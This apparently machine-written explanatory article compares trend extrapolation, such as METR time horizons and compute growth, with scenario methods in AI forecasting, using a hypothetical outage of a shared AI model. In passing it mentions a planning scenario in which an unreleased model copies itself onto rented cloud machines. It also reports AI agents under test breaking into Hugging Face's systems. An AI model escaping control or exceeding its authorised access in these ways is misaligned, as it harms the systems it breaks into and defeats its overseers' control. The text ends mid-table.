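# Scenario methods and trend extrapolation in AI forecasting

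## What do trends and scenarios each claim?

AI forecasting is the attempt to anticipate how artificial intelligence will develop and affect economies, governments and daily life. Much of the work follows one of two methods. In trend extrapolation, analysts fit a curve to past measurements and extend it to future dates. A common measurement is compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. In scenario work, analysts write coherent accounts of several ways the future could unfold, often with stakeholders, the people and organizations that an event would affect or that would have to respond to it. Many practitioners use both methods.

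Extrapolating a trend to 2030 gives a number that someone can check in 2030. A scenario usually has no probability attached, and its writers do not claim that it will happen, so it is not necessarily wrong if events turn out differently.

### A ten-day outage

Suppose that most firms in one country's financial sector rent the same AI model from a single developer and rely on it to sort insurance claims, screen payments for fraud and answer customers. Then the model goes down for ten days. People in the industry already worry about this kind of dependence. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a workshop on the concentration of AI providers in UK finance.

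The outage is a shock, a sudden event that pushes a system off its previous path. An amplifier is a feature of a system that makes the total effect of a shock larger than its direct effect. For example, if a rumour of a petrol shortage sends every driver to fill up on the same afternoon, the pumps run dry even when the original shortfall was small. The amplifier is the drivers' habit of copying each other. The direct effect of the outage is the loss of the work that the model would have done during those ten days. If a repair garage then cannot pay its staff because an insurer has not settled its claims, that additional loss reaches the garage through an amplifier.

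The two features of systems that matter most here are connectivity and concentration. Connectivity is how many links join the parts of a system, and how readily a failure passes along them. On a railway where trains share crews and platforms, for example, one late train can delay a dozen others. Concentration is how far a system depends on a few suppliers, models or sites. A sector can have one without much of the other. If its firms rent the same model but rarely deal with each other, the sector is concentrated but weakly connected. It is highly connected but not very concentrated if each firm runs its own model and they all settle payments with each other every night.

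A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities she states match how often the events happen. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about three in ten of those days.

### Four kinds of statement

People can make at least four kinds of statement about the outage, and each can fail in a different way. The figures here are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would show it wrong |
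|---|---|---|
| Point projection | By December 2028, 80% of the sector's firms will rely on this model. | The true share falls outside a margin of error that the forecaster named in advance. |
| Probability distribution | The longest outage of 2028 has a 90% chance of lasting under a day, a 9% chance of lasting from one day to just under ten, and a 1% chance of lasting ten days or more. | Over many such forecasts, frequencies differ from the stated probabilities. |
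| Conditional forecast | If the model is down for ten days, there is a 30% chance that at least one firm fails within three months. | The same comparison, but only over cases in which the condition came true. |
| Scenario | An account of the ten days: who notices first, which firms stop trading, who steps in. | A step that could not happen, or two steps that contradict each other. |

Point projections are the easiest to prove wrong. Wack (1985) gives an example from economics in *Scenarios*. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts had US output growing by 2.1% in 1982, but output fell by 1.8%. Almost every point projection is off by something, so a careful forecaster adds an interval. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted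 and the human researchers checked, describes an example. Three researchers extended a straight line through AI systems' scores on a forecasting test. The line reached the level of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

A full distribution is harder to refute. In January 2023, a team of experienced forecasters called Samotsvety put the chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) or a comparably transformative AI at about 28% by 2030, with a median arrival date around 2043. If such a system appeared in 2029, that would not prove the team wrong, since events with a 28% chance happen more than a quarter of the time. Nor would a failure to appear by 2060, because a median of 2043 leaves half of the probability for later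 dates or for never. A single outcome refutes a distribution outright only if the forecaster gave that outcome no chance. Otherwise, refuting it takes a long record of forecasts and a scoring rule, a formula that grades stated probabilities against what happened.

The conditional forecast has a simple algebra. Write O for the outage and F for the failure of a firm. Then

P(F | O) = P(F and O) / P(O).

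If P(O) is 1% and P(F | O) is 30%, the chance of both together is 0.3%. Two forecasters can disagree tenfold about how likely the outage is and still agree on the 30%, which is the figure a contingency planner needs. But a year without an outage can't test that figure. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts in this form, because a decision-maker can learn little from a bare 20% chance of some event about whether a given policy would change it. Their argument is sound, but a conditional probability does not by itself measure an effect. If a large cyberattack would both take down the model and drain the firms' accounts, failures will cluster in outage years even if the outage does little harm, and a backup model would then save fewer firms than a planner would expect from the 30%.

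Scenarios are judged by other criteria. The usual definition, from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. A forecast usually aims at a likely outcome, but a scenario can be improbable, as *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of an OTexts online textbook, points out. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) needed explicit criteria because they were writing a program to generate scenarios. They took four from the literature: the events must be possible, be consistent with one another, bear on the decision at hand, and challenge what the organisation expects. A fifth requires the scenarios in a set to differ in structure rather than be variations on one base case. Their example of inconsistency is an oil embargo that stays in force after the cartel behind it has split. In the outage case, a scenario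 would be similarly inconsistent if every firm switched to a working backup on day two yet had no model of any kind on day five.

All of those tests can be applied in advance, but a set of scenarios can still prove inadequate if what happens falls outside all of them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites the influenza pandemic scenario that topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Preparations for it did not allow for transmission by people without symptoms, which turned out to be a defining feature of COVID-19. The influenza scenario was possible, but planners had prepared for it too narrowly.

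Detail can also mislead, because each extra step makes an account more vivid and less probable. A story of ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, has a chance of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Sceptics make this complaint about *AI 2027*, a narrative from 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research, while defenders reply that critics of a detailed story have to name the step they doubt. Both are right, but the point about probability matters only when someone offers the story as a forecast. *AI 2027* comes close to that. It puts dates on events, and the median estimates behind it have since moved later, towards 2030, so readers can fairly judge its dates as forecasts.

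### Where the methods came from

Scenario planning took shape after the Second World War, and Herman Kahn refined it at RAND, then mainly a centre for military research (Mitchell, *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*). *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces Kahn's move from thermonuclear war to business. In December 1969 his Hudson Institute began a study of the future of the corporation, at a time when management writers complained that forecasts could only extend past trends. Pierre Wack, then at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's approach and tried it there. He combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of France's oil regulations, into four scenarios, but they gave managers nothing to act on. Later scenarios at Shell separated real uncertainties from "predetermined elements", events that have already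 occurred but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. For example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges makes high water at Benares days later close to certain. Wack, who ran the department and was therefore judging his own work, said this approach prepared Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. Harvard Business Review (2013) is more guarded, holding that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction. Governments have since adopted the method through foresight units, such as the one in the UK's Government Office for Science.

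The other lineage starts with Moore's law, the observation from the 1960s that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used hardware growth to predict when human-level AI would arrive, arguing that it would follow once ordinary machines matched the brain's computing capacity. Later reviews found that algorithms, data and training methods also matter. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. That same year, Ajeya Cotra combined estimates of the compute behind biological intelligence with projections of future compute supply and arrived at a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Two years later she moved it to about 2040. The research group Epoch AI now tracks the compute used to train leading models,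 which has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to figures in Sarma and colleagues. Others track scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, or the length of task a model can complete, as the evaluation group METR does.

Scenario methods and trend extrapolation overlap more than their founders' disagreements suggest. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are so often right that managers still trust them when the world changes. Sarma and colleagues make the same criticism when they say that extrapolation assumes continuity. Yet Shell's scenario team also did plenty of trend extrapolation. They projected the ratio of Iran's oil reserves to its production and found that it fell quickly in all of their scenarios. They concluded from this shared result that Iran would switch from expanding output to raising prices.

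### Trajectories and shocks

Most published AI scenarios describe trajectories that differ mainly in how fast AI improves. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) groups its five futures by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. A workshop in Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* uses a slow scenario and a fast one. The five futures in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* depend on two variables, one of which is whether automated research drives rapid growth in capability. These scenarios help with decisions that play out over years, such as how to pay for retraining or what to tax if wages shrink as a share of income. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*, which came out of a scenario exercise in December 2025, explicitly takes this long view and treats AI as a transition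 for the whole economy instead of a standard technology shock.

A shock-centred scenario starts from an event and follows its consequences and the responses to it. Mengesha and colleagues preferred cases with clear triggers or tangible harms because these make it clear when a crisis begins and where someone could intervene. For instance, they imagine an unreleased model copying itself onto rented cloud machines, which is enough detail to ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers could stop it. They fault the Government Office for Science for exploring possible worlds without saying what government must be able to do in them, but grant that the exploration may be a necessary first step. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because the Office also suggests that departments test their plans against unanticipated shocks.

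The same shock can occur on several trajectories. Mengesha and colleagues compared their own scenarios with the Office's five worlds and found that each scenario fitted at least two. However, this was a first pass by a small team, and most of the scenarios were closer to the fastest world than to the slowest. The ten-day outage scenario assumes less than most. It requires wide reliance on one model and a fault that takes ten days to fix, and both could arise even if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

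Leaving shocks out of a trajectory may matter little at first and more later. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) simulates four types of scenario that differ in which shocks and amplification rules they include. The early years look broadly alike in all four. After that, the differences in mechanism largely determine how far outcomes spread, how long disturbances last and how extreme the worst cases become. These results come from a model and do not isolate what the narrative itself contributes, but they give planners reason to doubt that a trajectory which fits the first few years also captures the extremes.

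### Two questions

Trend data can reveal some of the amplifiers. A series on adoption shows how many firms use AI, and a series on market share shows how many use the same supplier. The Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced models to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. But if the firms' backup model runs in the same data centre as the model that failed, no series will show that link unless somebody has already thought to count it. The firms' own engineers might identify it in a scenario workshop, but the participants might instead settle on a plausible link that does not exist.

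It is also unclear what calibration can mean for a shock that has never happened, because there is no past frequency to compare a probability with. Members of the Bank of England's consortium cautioned against trying to forecast specific outcomes and preferred wargames, simulations in which participants play through a crisis. Official planning sometimes requires a forecast anyway. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that its assessors judge less likely than once in 100,000 years, so somebody has to estimate a novel risk's likelihood before it can be included. Private decisions can also imply a probability. If a backup model costs a firm £1 million a year and would save it £50 million in a ten-day outage, the backup pays for itself, on average, only when the yearly chance of such an outage is above 2%. A firm that rejects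 the backup because of its cost is acting as though the chance were lower, even if nobody has written down an estimate. It is hard to say what would make one such estimate better than another before the first outage has happened.

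## How does trend extrapolation work, and how accurate has it been?

To extrapolate a trend, an analyst picks a quantity that someone has measured repeatedly, takes its logarithm, decides how many years of data to use, fits a straight line and extends it to a future date. The analyst should then say how far off the result could be. The logarithm is there because many quantities in AI have grown by a roughly constant factor each year, and growth of that kind makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If a quantity H doubles every d days, its value at a later date t is

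H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d),

where H₀ is the value at the starting date t₀. An error in H₀ shifts every later value by the same percentage, while an error in d does more damage the further ahead the analyst looks.

### Estimating compute

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model, so researchers estimate it. One way is to calculate it from the model's size and the amount of training text, if both are known. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) for each parameter, per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations (6 × 175 billion × 300 billion).

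When a model's size is unknown, researchers estimate its training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the running time. Any of these figures can be a guess, and the result for a secretive developer may be wrong by a factor of several. Such errors matter less for a long trend. If compute grows fourfold a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two misplaces the model by only six months.

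### From test results to a time horizon

Compute is an input to AI development, but forecasters usually want to know what the models will be able to do. Benchmarks measure this, but according to Sarma and colleagues, leading ones often saturate within two years of release: models get nearly everything right, and scores stop rising. The next benchmark has a different scale, so there is no long series to fit a line to. METR's solution was to put three sets of tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains this approach for general readers. The easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds. In the hardest set, most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

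METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent (a model with tools that works through a task in many steps) attempt each task six times. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success as a function of the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

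P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^β),

where T is the time the task takes a person and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the chance is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would succeed on about 72% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

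The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. METR compares the human times with what a new hire or freelance contractor would need, and an employee who already knows the code would often be quicker.

### One starting point, three projections

Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, January 2026), a revised set of estimates, puts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. It also reports doubling times for three windows of data. Projecting one year ahead from 320 minutes gives very different results depending on which doubling time is used.

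| Data used for the fit | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | about 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | about 37 hours |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | about 93 hours |

The starting value, the formula and the source of the data are the same in every row, so the choice of window alone produces the nearly fivefold spread, from half a working week to more than two working weeks.

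Fitting a trend to a longer window uses more data but may average over periods that have little in common, while a shorter window picks up changes in growth sooner but risks mistaking noise for a change. METR's original report noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that only six data points supported that estimate. The post accepts the faster rate as real but expects it to fade in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been shifting compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, and that they can't keep doing so once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the budget. Choosing a window therefore usually involves an assumption about why growth changed, even if the analyst presents only a fitted line.

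The projection has other sources of error besides the choice of window. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so even on the slowest trend the projection could be anywhere from 10 to 44 hours. The doubling time for the middle window has an interval of 107 to 161 days, which would widen the 37-hour projection to a range of about 26 to 57 hours. Starting from the latest model instead of the fitted line is also questionable. If Opus 4.5 happened to do unusually well on these tasks, the projection for a year later would be too high as well.

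The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. Older models did worse on the new set and some newer ones did better. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

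In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that changes every task's time by the same proportion moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

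Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for an AI. He refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR's estimates of the time horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 3.5 minutes, and by early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour. Part of the fast growth in those years may therefore reflect an easy stretch of the scale, which is a reason for caution about trends fitted to data that begin there.

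### Where the forecasts landed

The best-known failure came from extrapolating a trend in training compute. OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute" estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Extending that trend by five years would have predicted growth of about 200,000-fold. At fivefold a year, within the longer-run range that Sarma and colleagues report, compute would grow about 3,000-fold over the same period. The 2018 post described its own period well enough, but the rate did not last. Chips were not getting cheaper nearly that fast, so developers could have sustained it only by multiplying their spending every year.

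Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, its previous flagship model, released earlier that year. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so the trend of rising training compute may not have ended. But GPT-5 showed that a model can be more capable without using more training compute, so an analyst who used compute to predict capability would have been wrong here even with a perfect compute estimate.

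Extrapolations of time horizons have mostly been too low. METR first published its trend in March 2025, with a doubling time of about seven months, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes. Nine months of growth at that rate gives about 2 hours 20 minutes for late November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 on the same set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes. A four-month doubling time, in the middle of the range METR had tentatively suggested for the period since 2024, gives about 4 hours 25 minutes. The trend since 2024 was therefore more accurate in this retrospective test, but not decisively, because the interval around the Opus 4.5 estimate was wide enough to include the slower projection.

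A METR researcher described a similar error in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). On 14 January 2026, the researcher forecast the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. The researcher raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The researcher then thought the forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

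This revision was a reasonable judgement, but it rested on a weak measurement. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In that time, a horizon of 320 minutes would grow to about 7, 8 or 10 hours at the three doubling times in the table. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which is above all three, but its uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours includes them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. Results on individual tasks were stronger evidence, as Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

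One extrapolation also underestimated how quickly models would improve at answering without first writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026, and its median prediction was that the time horizon under this restriction could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same team, put the time horizon of OpenAI's newest model at probably 15–40 minutes. Even the bottom of the team's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028. The estimate is rough because Astra was also close to the ceiling of these tasks.

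These cases don't establish an accuracy rate. They cover only a few quantities, the time-horizon cases all fall within less than two years, and forecasters are more likely to write about a striking miss than about a projection that came out roughly right. As Sarma and colleagues say, the field has no resolved forecasts of the arrival of artificial general intelligence on which to calibrate. In these cases, a line fitted to several years of data has given the right direction and often the right order of magnitude a year ahead. The rate of change it gave has been much less reliable, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

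### When the measure runs out

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if some of its tasks are too hard for the model, and by early 2026 few were. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded task set as nearly saturated. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

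The lowest of the three projections from January was 19 hours, so all three are too high to be distinguished using the tasks that produced the starting value. Those tasks reached that limit before the forecasts came due.

A shortage of hard tasks also causes problems below the test's ceiling. *How to game the METR plot* notes that an earlier version of the test had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two more successes could raise a model's measured time horizon considerably. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises, which developers have commercial reasons to train for. The post argues that progress on the skills developers are working on may not carry over to others. It does not accuse anyone of training models to do well on the chart.

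*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update of 20 November 2026. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but results were weaker on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of their designs useful. The update extends the trend, but it can't clearly settle whether January's forecast was right, because a new set of tasks can change the slope by itself, as the move to 228 tasks showed.

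### The case for extending the line

Predictions that a trend will slow have often done worse than extrapolation. Moore's law is the standard example, since engineers and journalists announced its end many times during decades in which chips kept improving. In AI, a forecaster who assumed in March 2025 that time horizons would level off within the year would have missed by more than one who extended METR's slowest trend line. METR does not fit a curve that flattens out, because it has seen no sign of slowing in its data. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A forecaster who expects a slowdown needs other evidence for when it will come.

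This argument has some selection bias. Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and few people remember trends that ended, such as the 3.4-month doubling of compute. Continued growth is a sensible default for a year or so, and someone who predicts a break should name its cause.

Trend extrapolation also makes mistakes easy to find. The METR researcher could see by February that there was a problem with a January forecast, because the forecast had a median and percentiles. A trend can contradict enthusiasts' forecasts as well as sceptics'. In May 2025 Second Thoughts argued that METR's results were evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, although many people had taken them as a sign that AI would replace most workers within five years.

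### What has to stay the same

Extrapolating a trend only makes sense if several things hold steady, starting with what the measure means. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Even the October rate is far below what a time horizon of 16 hours would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the horizon at 80% success. His figure for OpenAI's agents is about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and his figure for Google's is about nine minutes. Estimates derived from METR's trend are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

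A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than its size suggests, because real work would trail the benchmark by only about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80% task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. Other figures in OpenAI's report suggest faster progress. In October its agents succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, a higher rate than they achieved in March on tasks half as long. At that level of success, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. Both findings could be true, since agents may be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI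 also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

The measure may also mean something different for longer tasks. The METR researcher notes that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can split a month-long software project quite well. An agent that can handle 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them up, and its time horizon would rise sharply above the trend line. The researcher doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

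Steady growth in capability has depended on developers spending more each year on chips, staff and experiments, and a trend line can't show whether investors will keep funding this. Extrapolation also assumes that the process that turns these inputs into better models stays roughly the same, and by late 2026 there was evidence that it had not. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research.

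If METR is right, a trend line fitted to data from before October 2025 describes a process that no longer exists at Anthropic. This conclusion is tentative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. This explanation is partly compatible with METR's, because training compute is only one of the things Anthropic buys.

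The choice of models matters here as much as the choice of window did earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that the public models alone could fit a pattern of one jump and otherwise steady progress, but says the pattern no longer holds once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Figures from elsewhere suggest less acceleration. The Russian report says that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the index has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 since late 2024. Outside forecasters can fit trends only to the models they can see, so a change that begins inside a company may take months to reach their data.

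A sudden event can also redirect the inputs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because staff moved over from other areas, and that growth sped up significantly after the incident. Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary global slowdown in developing the most advanced models, and several rival companies supported him. None of this was visible in that spring's data on compute and capabilities.

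## How is a scenario built around a shock?

To build a scenario around a shock such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a team first chooses participants and asks them which uncertainties matter most. It combines the possible outcomes into candidate futures and discards those that make no sense. The team then introduces the shock, traces the responses and writes a narrative.

The UK's Government Office for Science has documented the early steps in detail. In 2023 it developed a set of AI scenarios for 2030, which it published in April 2025 and replaced in June 2026 because capabilities, investment and geopolitics had changed so much. The current scenarios are organised by the pace of AI progress and do not start from a shock, although departments can use them to test their plans against one. They also leave out UK government action, so that departments can try different policies in each scenario.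 A department that wanted to study the ten-day outage would have to add the outage and the responses to it.

### Choosing participants

A team needs people who understand the system and people who would have to make decisions in a crisis. The Office drew on more than 70 experts for its 2023 scenarios. For the update, 13 government departments and agencies took part in workshops, and the Office lists 16 outside experts who reviewed drafts or gave advice. Most of the 16 work at universities, research institutes or think tanks, and two work for the AI developers Google DeepMind and IBM.

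The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) consulted 20 experts for its AI scenarios and excluded people with direct ties to industry, to keep commercial interests out. This makes sense for scenarios about how fast AI will improve, since developers have a stake in the answer. Excluding them would make the outage harder to study, because the people who know where a firm's backup model runs mostly work for that firm or its suppliers. A team could instead ask people in industry for facts but have others choose the scenarios.

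### Combining uncertainties

Participants first list factors that could affect the outcome, then pick out the critical uncertainties, which are the factors that are both important and hard to predict. For the outage, these might include how many firms have a working backup and how long customers will wait before switching to a competitor. Important but predictable factors, such as the winter peak in insurance claims, go into every scenario as background.

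In 2023 the Office chose five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It turned each into an axis whose two ends were extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Choosing one end of each axis gives 32 combinations. This approach, known as morphological analysis, makes participants consider combinations they might not have thought of.

CFG used the same approach with more factors. Its team listed 25 that could change major policy or investment decisions, then kept nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, which gave 512 combinations. To keep the factors independent, CFG dropped two obvious shocks, a global economic crisis and a disruption of chip supplies from Taiwan, because it expected them to act mainly through other factors.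 Dropping them makes the grid tidier, but a shock-centred scenario has to start from such an event. CFG brought some shocks back when it wrote the narratives, one of which includes an invasion of Taiwan.

### Discarding combinations

Few people can judge dozens of complete futures, so teams usually look for outcomes that can't occur together. The Office tested each outcome against every other and removed implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. A few judgements can determine most of the result. With five axes of two outcomes each, ruling out a single pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32 combinations, and four well-chosen exclusions are enough to get down to 13.

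CFG published some of its reasons, so readers can check them. It ruled out worlds in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its rivals while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, unless there is an international agreement on AI development. Both conditions could hold if the leading developer were Chinese. CFG also ruled out an arms race between the US and China without automated AI research, because governments would probably not treat AI as such a high priority. That prediction is contestable. The Office's Open Frontier scenario comes close to the excluded combination, with slow progress in AI and a world split between American and Chinese spheres of influence.

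CFG gave a different kind of reason for leaving out worlds where powerful models are freely downloadable but there is no large-scale misuse. It thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, although it did not consider these worlds unlikely. This is a legitimate way to keep a set small, but it means a future may be missing from the set even if the team thought it possible.

The share of scenarios with a given outcome does not indicate how likely that outcome is. Unemployment reaches or exceeds recession levels in two of the Office's five current scenarios, but that does not make the chance of such unemployment 40%. The Office treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work, and CFG considered assigning them but decided against it.

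For the 2026 update, the Office separated labour displacement from adoption, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. This made six critical uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. There are 15,625 ways to combine six such scores, and the Office used research and expert judgement to arrive at these five:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
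|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means many developers compete and access is cheap, and a high score for security means systems mostly act as intended. The scores are relative to what is plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's.

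In the table, Take-Off is the only scenario with the most capable AI, and it also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. So if a plan fails there, a department can't tell from that scenario alone whether fast progress, unsafe systems or international rivalry caused the failure. No scenario combines very capable AI with low adoption, although the Office acknowledges that this could happen. The outage would fit most naturally into Transformation Economy, in which most users rely on two American developers.

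### Weighing the influences

Ruling pairs of factor states in or out is crude, because one factor may make an outcome less likely while another makes it more likely. The cross-impact balance method weighs these influences against each other. Participants score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of every other factor, for example from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

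Three factors that matter for the outage are whether firms share one model or spread their work across several, whether there are few suppliers or many, and whether firms have tested backups or none. Each row of this invented table shows how one factor's state affects the states of the other two.

| Influence of | Shared model | Spread | Few suppliers | Many | Tested backups | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
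| Shared model | – | – | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Spread | – | – | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Few suppliers | +2 | −2 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
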